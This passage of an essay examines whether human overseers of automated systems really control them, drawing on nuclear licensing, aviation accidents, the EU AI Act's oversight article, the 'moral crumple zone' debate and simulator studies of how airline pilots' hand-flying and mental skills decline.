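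New reactors can be designed to avoid the question. In March 2026 the NRC finished new licensing rules for advanced reactors, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported. The rules create a class of plants that meet the safety criteria without relying on any human action to limit an accident. These plants use "generally licensed" operators instead of the individually licensed ones that other reactors need, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. Their designers therefore avoid some of the rules about operators.

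An automatic system that replaces an operator also needs to be shown to work. The 1982 study assumed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and demonstrating that rate by whole-system tests alone would take nearly 30,000 trials without a failure. Less than a year after the study, the automatic shutdown at Salem failed. It was not one of the systems the NRC staff had proposed to automate, but any automatic control can have the same weakness, a shared fault that disables both the main device and its backup. Engineers can test a machine far more often than they can test a crew, and they can combine test data on its parts. If they haven't done so, automation only replaces one unproven safeguard with another.

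### Failures that nobody foresaw

A demonstration needs a scenario, so it can cover only failures that someone has thought of. Critics add that people are most useful in the failures no one has thought of, because they can improvise. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which left the pilots unable to move the rudder, elevators or ailerons. They steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Investigators later had other pilots attempt the landing in a simulator and concluded that landing safely was virtually impossible. No safety analysis would have given credit for the action that saved most of the people on board.

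Defenders can accept all of this, because their rule applies to what a designer may count on, and nobody proposed removing the throttles. If the designers had counted on pilots to improvise, they might have accepted a weaker hydraulic system. After the crash, the manufacturer modified the aircraft so that damage to the tail would no longer drain all three hydraulic systems. Engineers can also often build an improvised solution into the machine. In 1995 NASA landed a similar but undamaged aircraft using software that steered by engine thrust alone, although airlines did not adopt it.

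Improvisation can also make things worse, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, where operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. Successful rescues become famous, so they are a poor guide to how often departing from the plan helps. Trainers can still test some of the underlying ability. When the NRC closed the 1982 issue, one of the improvements it cited was a new kind of emergency procedure, based on symptoms. Operators respond to what they can see, such as a falling water level, without first working out which accident they are in. Trainers can test this with faults that are new to the crew, though not with faults that nobody has imagined.

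This reply works less well when the designer has removed the control. A passenger in a car without a steering wheel can't improvise a way to steer it. Whether that matters depends largely on what the machine can do in a situation it can't handle. A car can usually slow down and stop, although some places are dangerous to stop in. A reactor can shut down but still needs cooling, so the design has to provide it until help can arrive. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so doing without a pilot who can deal with the unexpected is much harder.

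Keeping an uncredited control also has a drawback, because operators may forget how to use it while it stays on the panel for years. A plant has to maintain the skills behind its credited actions, since its safety case depends on them, but it has little reason to train operators on uncredited ones. If there is an accident, an investigator will still find the control and may ask why nobody used it.

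## Two views of the named human: needed for accountability, or placed to take the blame

An investigator who finds an unused control will also ask who was supposed to use it. When that person could rarely have changed the outcome, people disagree about whether naming them served accountability or mainly protected whoever built or bought the machine.

### Why a decision needs someone to answer for it

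Two critics of the named human also make much of the case for having one. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, lists reasons people object when a government lets a computer decide about them. The computer applies fixed rules and can't adapt to a case its designers didn't expect. The person affected often gets no notice and no real way to challenge the result. People also find it dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them. An official who makes the final decision can at least listen, explain the decision and change it.

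In some fields, the law already makes a named human accountable. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft and the final authority over it, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this, so everyone knows before take-off who makes the final decisions.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should stay in control of lethal force, and so morally responsible for it, but they had no detailed account of what that control consisted of. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control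 and also applies them to self-driving cars.

They first argue that a person's presence "in the loop" is not enough for control, since someone whose whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. For a better standard, they use the account of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may see a very good reason to go outside and help somebody but still be unable to do it, because their way of deciding doesn't respond to reasons well enough. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

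Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of how people decide. Their tracking condition requires the people and machine together to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind the system and to the relevant facts around it. If the facts changed in a way that mattered to those people, the system's behaviour would have to change too. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A reviewer who signs whatever the computer proposes fails in a similar way, because different facts in the file would not change whether they signed.

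The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group then meets only half of the condition. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) defines in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

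Neither condition requires a person beside the machine. Some writers on weapons want a human to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think control is possible without this, provided the people who designed or deployed the system understood it well enough. A car could therefore be under human control without a steering wheel, and having an alert driver might not be enough. They also want tracing to ensure that there are people "capable and motivated" to prevent the harm, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards.

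The two conditions can be hard to apply. How reliably a system has to respond depends on what is reasonable for each purpose, and people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant. A system can also meet both conditions while being used for a bad goal. For example, a commander might knowingly use a weapon for an unlawful attack, although it would then be clear who is responsible.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

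European law turns the same concern into a list of abilities. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or migration. Makers must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to do five things:

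- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The EU's earlier General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, this right doesn't apply if an employee clicks "approve", and Green points out that this may reward an organisation for adding a nominal human. Regulators have since advised that a token gesture doesn't count. Under Article 14 itself, a click isn't enough, because the employee must have the ability to understand the output and reject it.

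Article 14 includes four of the five conditions for a working override in some form. It leaves out time, although nobody can interpret an output correctly without enough of it. Its item on automation bias is also weak, since a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. The overseer needs these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and there is no timed demonstration like the one the NRC expects of a reactor crew. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities as disproportionate.

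The duty in Article 14 does not apply yet, so makers can prepare for it but nobody can enforce it. It was due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it. The law firm Cooley reported that the amendment came into force on 27 July. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. For AI built into regulated products, it starts on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

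On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand, calling on nations to rally behind the principle that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for an international agreement, which Britain wants to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Like Article 14, this requires more than a human's presence, but it doesn't specify who has to step in or how quickly. Burnham's main worry was also AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, which naming an operator for each decision would do little to address.

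### The moral crumple zone

Elish is more concerned with what happens after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator nearest to a failure absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for it, which protects the technology. Elish also mentions that operators tend to become "liability sponges", who soak up responsibility when it is unclear who else should bear it. The moral crumple zone is a wider idea that covers blame in newspapers and official reports as well as in court. It can result from how a system is set up, even if nobody was looking for a scapegoat.

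Under US certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot takes over and then crashes, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame. Elish thinks this is how the crew of Air France 447 came to be blamed after the plane's autopilot disconnected and it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

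### Three Mile Island

Her other main case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from one of the plant's two reactors. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

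A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident. The operators assumed that the valve had closed, so they did not heed other signs of the leak. The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, and in the first 100 minutes the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of water, more than a third of its capacity.

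Emergency pumps had started automatically to inject water at high pressure and could have replaced the water being lost. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure in the cooling system. They had learned to keep it within set limits, because the pressure is hard to control if the tank fills. The stuck valve was at the top of the tank, so the level rose even while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut the pumps back. The core overheated, and more than a third of it melted. No deaths were directly attributed to the accident.

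The President's Commission found that the operators were "conditioned" to watch the level in the pressurizer. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not warn them that the reactor would keep losing coolant until they closed a second valve, the block valve. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size. A similar incident had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an operator there recalls that they too had turned off the high-pressure pumps, because "we were told to do it that way". This is one person's recollection, but it fits the investigators' findings on training.

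Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on an NRC report began by reporting that the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one because they couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor. It mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often badly designed. Elish traces this coverage to press releases from the plant's managers, the state governor's office and the NRC. The President's Commission described systemic problems at length, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish argues that these accounts left out the designers of the control room and the managers, who had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

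A few headlines and a documentary can't show how most of the public divided the blame, and the Associated Press partly excused the operators by saying they couldn't tell what was going on. Still, the investigators' findings support her main point. The operators made their decisions with a poor procedure and with a light and training that misled them, and other people were responsible for all three.

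Three Mile Island is also a case of an override doing harm. Operators used a manual control to override automatic pumps that were working, whereas at Salem they used one to make up for an automatic system that had failed. A journalist in the documentary says that the Three Mile Island plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had not intervened. Elish quotes this as an example of blaming the operators, but it is correct about the pumps, and the operators may still have acted reasonably on what they had been told. Operators need to be able to reduce the flow when there really is too much water, so the accident doesn't show that the designers should have removed the control.

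### Green's case against oversight policies

Green is concerned with written policies and with harm that rarely becomes major news. The paper surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

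The first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often reject the advice of risk-scoring software, but doing so typically makes decisions worse, such as when they detain people it recommended for release. Even the seven more demanding policies rely on remedies that seem to do little. In several experiments, explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong answers more. Green also sees a mismatch in governments buying these algorithms because they predict better than officials do, then asking the same officials to judge the quality of the predictions.

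The second objection is that an oversight rule makes people comfortable with an algorithm they would otherwise reject. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and the fairness of using it at sentencing, but it allowed judges to use the scores as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that is never allowed to change a sentence is useless, and one that does change sentences has to be good enough to do so. This criticism is slightly overstated, because the court's finding about the sentence applied only to Loomis's appeal, and a score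 can influence a decision without determining it. Still, it is hard to see how discretion resolves the court's doubts about accuracy if judges tend to use that discretion badly.

*Loomis* also complicates the test of removing an override to see what changes. Removing the judge's discretion but keeping COMPAS might hardly change sentences. But the court would not have allowed COMPAS without that discretion, so the realistic alternative was sentencing without a score. If Green is right, a weak override can have a large effect by getting the tool approved.

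Oversight also lets an organisation describe the same algorithm in two ways. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of a program that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics pointed to its limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that its staff had to review. Green argues that managers can take credit for the algorithm if things go well and blame the staff if they go badly.

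Green's evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that people "cannot" provide oversight. The paper cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green also accepts that better design may help, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the computer's suggestion. The evidence therefore supports requiring agencies to show that their oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails.

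### Whether a prop can make anyone accountable

Most people think it is fair to blame someone for a harm only if that person could have done otherwise. By that standard, a human who is there only for show is no use even to people who want a named human for accountability. If ProPublica's account of Cigna is right, the signature on a denial gave the patient the name of a doctor who had not considered the claim and could not explain the decision.

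Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can't rely on quite this argument, because the theory they borrow, Fischer and Ravizza's, doesn't require that a responsible person could have changed the outcome. A reviewer might read a file carefully and approve a plainly wrong denial, not knowing that the "reject" button was disconnected and the denial would have gone through anyway. On this theory, the reviewer can still be to blame, because the decision responded to reasons and was the reviewer's own. But the override still couldn't have protected the patient, and whoever disconnected the button has more to answer for. A reviewer who never opens the file doesn't meet even this weaker standard, because nothing in the file could have changed the decision.

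Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice provides a better defence. A drunk driver who cannot react in time is still responsible for the crash because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, people who accept a job as overseer may be responsible for failures they can no longer prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. A doctor who finds that the job leaves no time to read files would then have a duty to object. But the manager who set the pace knew at least as much and had more power to change it, so this reasoning usually makes others responsible as well as the operator.

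Defenders can also argue that an overseer doesn't have to prevent a mistake at the time, as long as someone can later explain the decision and correct it. This helps someone who has lost an income because of a computer's mistake. But the later reviewer also needs the time, skill and authority to reverse the decision, so this review can also be only for show. Green adds that it leaves people whom the decision has already harmed to seek a review, and many of them don't know they can.

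Naming a responsible human may make little difference in court. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that it may be hard to convict someone who lacked them, however much politicians want a human to be responsible. Some other forms of liability don't require proof that an individual was at fault, so victims can receive compensation without a named operator.

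### Unfair blame and working controls

Readers can just as easily draw too much from Elish's cases. Unfair blame in the press doesn't show whether the operators' controls worked. She writes that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information or authority to correct the problem. They certainly lacked information, but they had enough authority to cut back the emergency pumps, and the leak stopped once somebody closed the block valve. Both controls worked as intended. A light that showed the leaking valve's true position would have made the block valve much more useful, while removing the block valve because operators had been blamed unfairly would have made the plant more dangerous. Elish also accepts that the Air France pilots could in theory have recovered easily from 30,000 feet.

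A wrongful arrest in Detroit involved both a usable override and misplaced blame. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief said the software hadn't failed and blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The detective could have investigated further before the arrest, so the override was usable, and Green agrees that the officers should have done better. But according to Green, the same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the suppliers had chosen to rely on it, and disciplining the two officers did not address that choice.

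Elish gives one counterexample herself. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to give massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had no way of knowing what the machine was doing unless a patient complained of pain, and the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake". This suggests that operators attract blame when they appear to have had control, in which case an override that only appears to give control could leave them worse off than having none, though one case can't establish this. Elish also points out that the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer.

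The two views overlap, because a designer or a manager can satisfy tracing, and Green's proposal also moves responsibility toward people in those roles. It would require a government agency to justify in writing why it wants an algorithm and to show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the document, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. The person who signs the document would have had months to decide and the power to refuse, which is far more control than a clerk has over a single case. This review could also become a formality if nobody reads the document or the agency has already bought the software.

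### Deliberate and accidental blame-shifting

Elish writes that a person can end up as a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally", and critics of a particular system don't always say which they mean. The autopilot rule is an accidental case, because regulators had an ordinary reason to certify the machine on its own and the blame fell on pilots as a side effect. The designers at Three Mile Island presumably did not choose a misleading light to have someone to blame.

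Rules against "solely" automated decisions give organisations a motive to add a nominal human, but that motive does not prove they intend the person to take the blame. Their lawyers may have misread the rule, or their managers may honestly expect the person to catch mistakes. What an organisation knows about its reviewers' work is stronger evidence of intent. An employer that measures how quickly its reviewers work, as ProPublica reported of Cigna, probably knows whether they have time to read the files. But it may care more about cost than about errors, which is a different fault from planning to blame the reviewers.

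Better evidence would show why the organisation kept the person. The clearest would be a document that recommends human sign-off as legal protection while accepting that it won't prevent errors. A contract that makes the operator liable for faults they can't detect would also suggest that the person was put there to take the blame. So would a system that carefully records each approval but doesn't show the reviewer the information needed to refuse one.

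Without documents like these, a design can often be read either way. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars change lanes by themselves only after the driver had "signed off" by using the turn signal. Elish cites this as a case where the driver is "at once superfluous and essential". The requirement could be a way to make the driver responsible for the manoeuvre, or a sensible way to make the driver look first. A company that wanted drivers to look would have good reason to test whether they did, and to change the design if they didn't. If it found that drivers were signalling without looking, left the design alone and then cited the signal in its defence after a crash, it would be much harder to call the blame-shifting accidental.

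## Does practice preserve the skill? Evidence from airline flying

Airline flying is a good test of Bainbridge's claim that people lose the skills a machine takes over. The autopilot flies most of each trip, but the pilots must be ready to fly by hand at any moment. Researchers can measure how well they do it because training simulators record the aircraft's path and the pilot's control inputs.

### Hand skills and mental skills

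In *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971), Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups to fly on instruments in a simulator, one for twice as long as the other, and tested both after four months without practice. Both groups controlled the aircraft's path less precisely than before, but the loss was never enough to matter in flight. Their memory for procedures had declined much more.

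Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe this as a difference between "hand-eye" skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, and cognitive skills, such as remembering the next step, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is wrong. They see the same difference in US rules for private flying. A pilot without passengers may fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but may fly on instruments only if the gap is no longer than six months.

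Airline pilots fly constantly, but they spend much of that time watching automation do the work. Casner and colleagues studied whether watching is enough to keep their skills. The 16 volunteers flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two said they ever practised this at work without a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls.

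The pilots flew a simulator at three levels of automation. At the highest, the autopilot flew the aircraft. At the middle level, the pilot moved the controls but followed the flight director, while an automatic throttle managed the engines. At the lowest, the pilot had neither autopilot nor flight director. In a separate test, the researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, so pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and a paper chart.

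The researchers counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as a speed more than 10 knots from the one assigned.

| Task | Help removed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stay lined up with the runway | Autopilot and flight director | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Stay on the correct descent path | Autopilot and flight director | 2 of 16 pilots |
| Hold the assigned speed on the approach | Autopilot and flight director | 3 of 48 assignments |
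| Hold the assigned speed after abandoning the landing | Autopilot and flight director | 12 of 32 assignments |
| Set the final approach course | Flight management computer | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | Flight management computer | 3 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the missed approach point | Flight management computer | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | Flight management computer | 6 of 16 pilots |

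The missed approach point is where a crew that can't see the runway must give up the landing and climb away. Four pilots passed two nautical miles or more to one side of it, and three announced that they had reached it at least three miles too early or too late. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation test without a serious error. Nearly all of them could still operate the beacon receivers. They made errors because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

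Hand control held up better, and the few pilots who strayed from the approach path noticed quickly and broke off the landing. The exception was speed control during the busy climb away from an abandoned landing, where pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it. Casner and colleagues call hand control "largely intact", which is fair for steady flying but slightly overstates how well pilots handled the hardest part, this climb.

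The last test covered instrument failures, and the researchers secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but 12 still followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters were working. Then the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong. Again all 16 noticed, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added power. Half had the problem under control after no more than 2 warnings, and the other half set off between 4 and 13 warnings.

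These pilots met the first of the five conditions for a working override, which is noticing the need to act. They suspected a problem, but many lacked the skill to diagnose it before the aircraft got into trouble. A real crew might have done better, because the second pilot in the simulator worked for the researchers and had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes, except during the failures, what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7% of the time when they had neither autopilot nor flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76), but their manual control of the aircraft was no worse. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots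 get some practice from mentally following what the computer is doing, but not from daydreaming while it flies.

That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true correlation with navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause could also be something else, such as a general difference between careful and careless pilots. To find out, somebody would have to train one group to monitor more actively and test whether their skills lasted longer than other pilots' skills.

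Seven of the pilots had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures in their airline's training, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues think that such training may cover only a few familiar faults. That would fit the experiment by Burkolter and colleagues, in which students who drilled particular faults were best at diagnosing those same faults. But a comparison of such small groups could easily miss a moderate benefit. The airspeed test was also so hard that at least six of the seven must have set off the stall warning, which would have made any benefit from practice hard to detect.

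### Recent practice and career experience

Casner and colleagues found no link between recent practice and hand control, but two larger studies found one. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009, published with colleagues as a journal article in 2010), Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. The pilots flew a simulated approach by hand in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no flight director or automatic throttle. The cloud was too low for them to see the runway, so they also had to abandon the landing.

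An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as good and 22% as tolerable but weak. Their total career flying hours had no detectable relation to their performance. The number of approaches they had flown by hand in the past month did, although the average was only three. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand that month held their speed more steadily on the approach (a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation). Years spent flying older, less automated airliners made no difference to how accurately the aircraft followed its path, though pilots with that background used gentler control movements in some parts of the test.

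The correlations come from about 50 of the pilots. Ebbatson compared roughly 70 measures of flying with recent practice and found 12 significant relationships. Chance alone would produce about four, so there is probably a real effect, but any one of the 12 could be due to chance. A bigger problem is that pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand. Those who are good at it may enjoy it and do it more, so the correlations may partly reflect skill leading to practice.

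Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, largely avoided this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. A European airline picked 126 of its pilots at random, and they flew a simulated approach to Munich without autopilot or flight director. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average career hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
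|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, even though they had more hours than short-haul pilots of the same rank. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than any other factor studied, and age and rank had only minor effects.

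*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared only the two extreme groups, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Seven of the 27 captains strayed outside the limits that pilots must keep to in a licence test, compared with two of the 30 first officers.

The short-haul pilots in these comparisons flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which weighs more than four times as much, so the type of aircraft may have affected the results. Haslbeck and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Statistical adjustment cannot fully remove the doubt, because nobody in the study flew both. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting long-haul crews fly some short routes to keep up their skills. If an airline chose the first of these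 crews at random, it would also learn how much the extra landings help.

In both Casner's and Haslbeck's studies, most pilots could still fly an approach by hand and a minority strayed too far. The results look further apart than they are because Casner's team counted only large errors and had no comparison group of pilots who flew by hand every day, while Haslbeck's team measured every deviation and so could detect a smaller decline. Together, the studies suggest that hand-flying skills fade slowly enough that an airline could overlook the loss until a pilot has to fly a difficult approach. The loss of mental skills is more serious, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Casner's 16 pilots and older experiments with people who had stopped flying altogether.

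Pilots are not good judges of their own skill either. In a study by Michael Gillen, 30 US airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres in a simulator without automation. About 75% said they practised basic instrument skills often, but their average grades were well below the official standard for airline pilots (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). This casts some doubt on Casner's and Ebbatson's figures for recent practice, which the pilots reported themselves.

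All of these studies used simulators. The pilots knew they were being watched and had usually had time to prepare. Ebbatson expects performance on real flights to be worse, especially in an emergency. His pilots had also just passed their annual licence check, so he was comparing people at or near their best. Although a simulator can reproduce a failure quite well, it can't easily reproduce the shock of an unexpected one during a routine flight.

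### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds, one of the co-pilots said they had lost the airspeed readings.

The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning once sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft then fell at about 10,000 feet per minute, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011). It hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the trouble began, killing everyone on board.

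When the airspeed reading is unreliable, the procedure is for the pilot to ignore it and set a nose angle and engine power known to be safe. Neither co-pilot called for this procedure. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the French investigation agency, the BEA, found that they had not been trained to use it at high altitude, or to fly by hand there at all. They had a lot of flying experience, but almost none of it was relevant, because airliners cruise on autopilot and an aircraft in thin air responds differently to the controls and has less room for error. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) concluded that pilots' training did not make up for their lack of hand-flying at such heights.

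In both Casner's simulator test and the Air France flight, pilots saw at once that the speeds were wrong, and then flew the aircraft towards a stall. More hand-flown landings might have done little for the Air France crew, because landing is a different task. Rehearsing this particular failure at this altitude would probably have helped more.

One accident can't show that such a rehearsal would have saved the aircraft. *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) reports that the BEA also found the co-pilots were startled. A calm rehearsal may not prepare anyone for that. The warning's design made things worse, because it fell silent when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. This gives some support to Elish's complaint that people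 blamed the crew too readily. But the crew's controls still worked, whereas in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes the automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Accident statistics don't show how much practice would help either. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, counted 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which airline crews lost control in flight. In 41 of them, safety reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the problem or wrong control inputs. These are different failings. A pilot who handles the aircraft well can still recognise a stall too late, and more landing practice would not change that.

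### Which skills the US rules exercise

The requirement that US airline pilots must meet most often is for recent experience. To serve on a type of aircraft, a pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in it, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. Pilots who don't meet this requirement must make three take-offs and landings under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach down to the lowest height the airline is allowed to use.

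Captains must also pass a proficiency check every 12 months and complete either a check or an approved simulator course every six months. Other pilots need a check or a simulator course every 12 months, and at least one of these every 24 months must be a check or a realistic simulated flight. Airlines with an approved alternative programme can use different intervals.

The newest requirement is "extended envelope training", which became compulsory in 2019. Section 121.423 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires pilots to practise these in an advanced simulator:

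- slow flight under manual control;
- loss of reliable airspeed under manual control;
- an instrument departure and arrival under manual control;
- recovery from an upset, in which the aircraft has tipped or pitched far outside its normal range;
- recovery from a bounced landing.

Pilots must also recover from a full stall. They repeat the bounced landing every 36 months and everything else every 24.

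| Requirement | What it exercises | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Hand control near the ground | Flight at altitude, navigation, instrument failures |
| Proficiency checks and simulator courses | Standard manoeuvres, engine failures, emergency procedures | Surprise, unfamiliar faults, regular practice between sessions |
| Extended envelope training | False speed readings, stalls, upsets | Navigation without the computer, faults that are not on the list |

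A recent landing is weak evidence that a pilot can fly without instrument guidance. The autopilot may have flown nearly all of the approach, and the flight director may have shown the pilot what to do for the rest. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged between two and four landings a month, more than twice what the US rule requires, but they still flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. The rule pilots must meet most often also mainly protects hand-eye skills, which Mengelkoch and colleagues found last longest.

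A proficiency check covers much more, including an approach flown by hand with an engine out. But an examiner judged more than a fifth of Ebbatson's pilots to be weak just after they had all passed their check. Leonidov complains that the manual part of a check is usually brief and is part of a larger exercise, so pilots can pass it without having flown by hand much during the year. They also know when the check is coming and can prepare for it.

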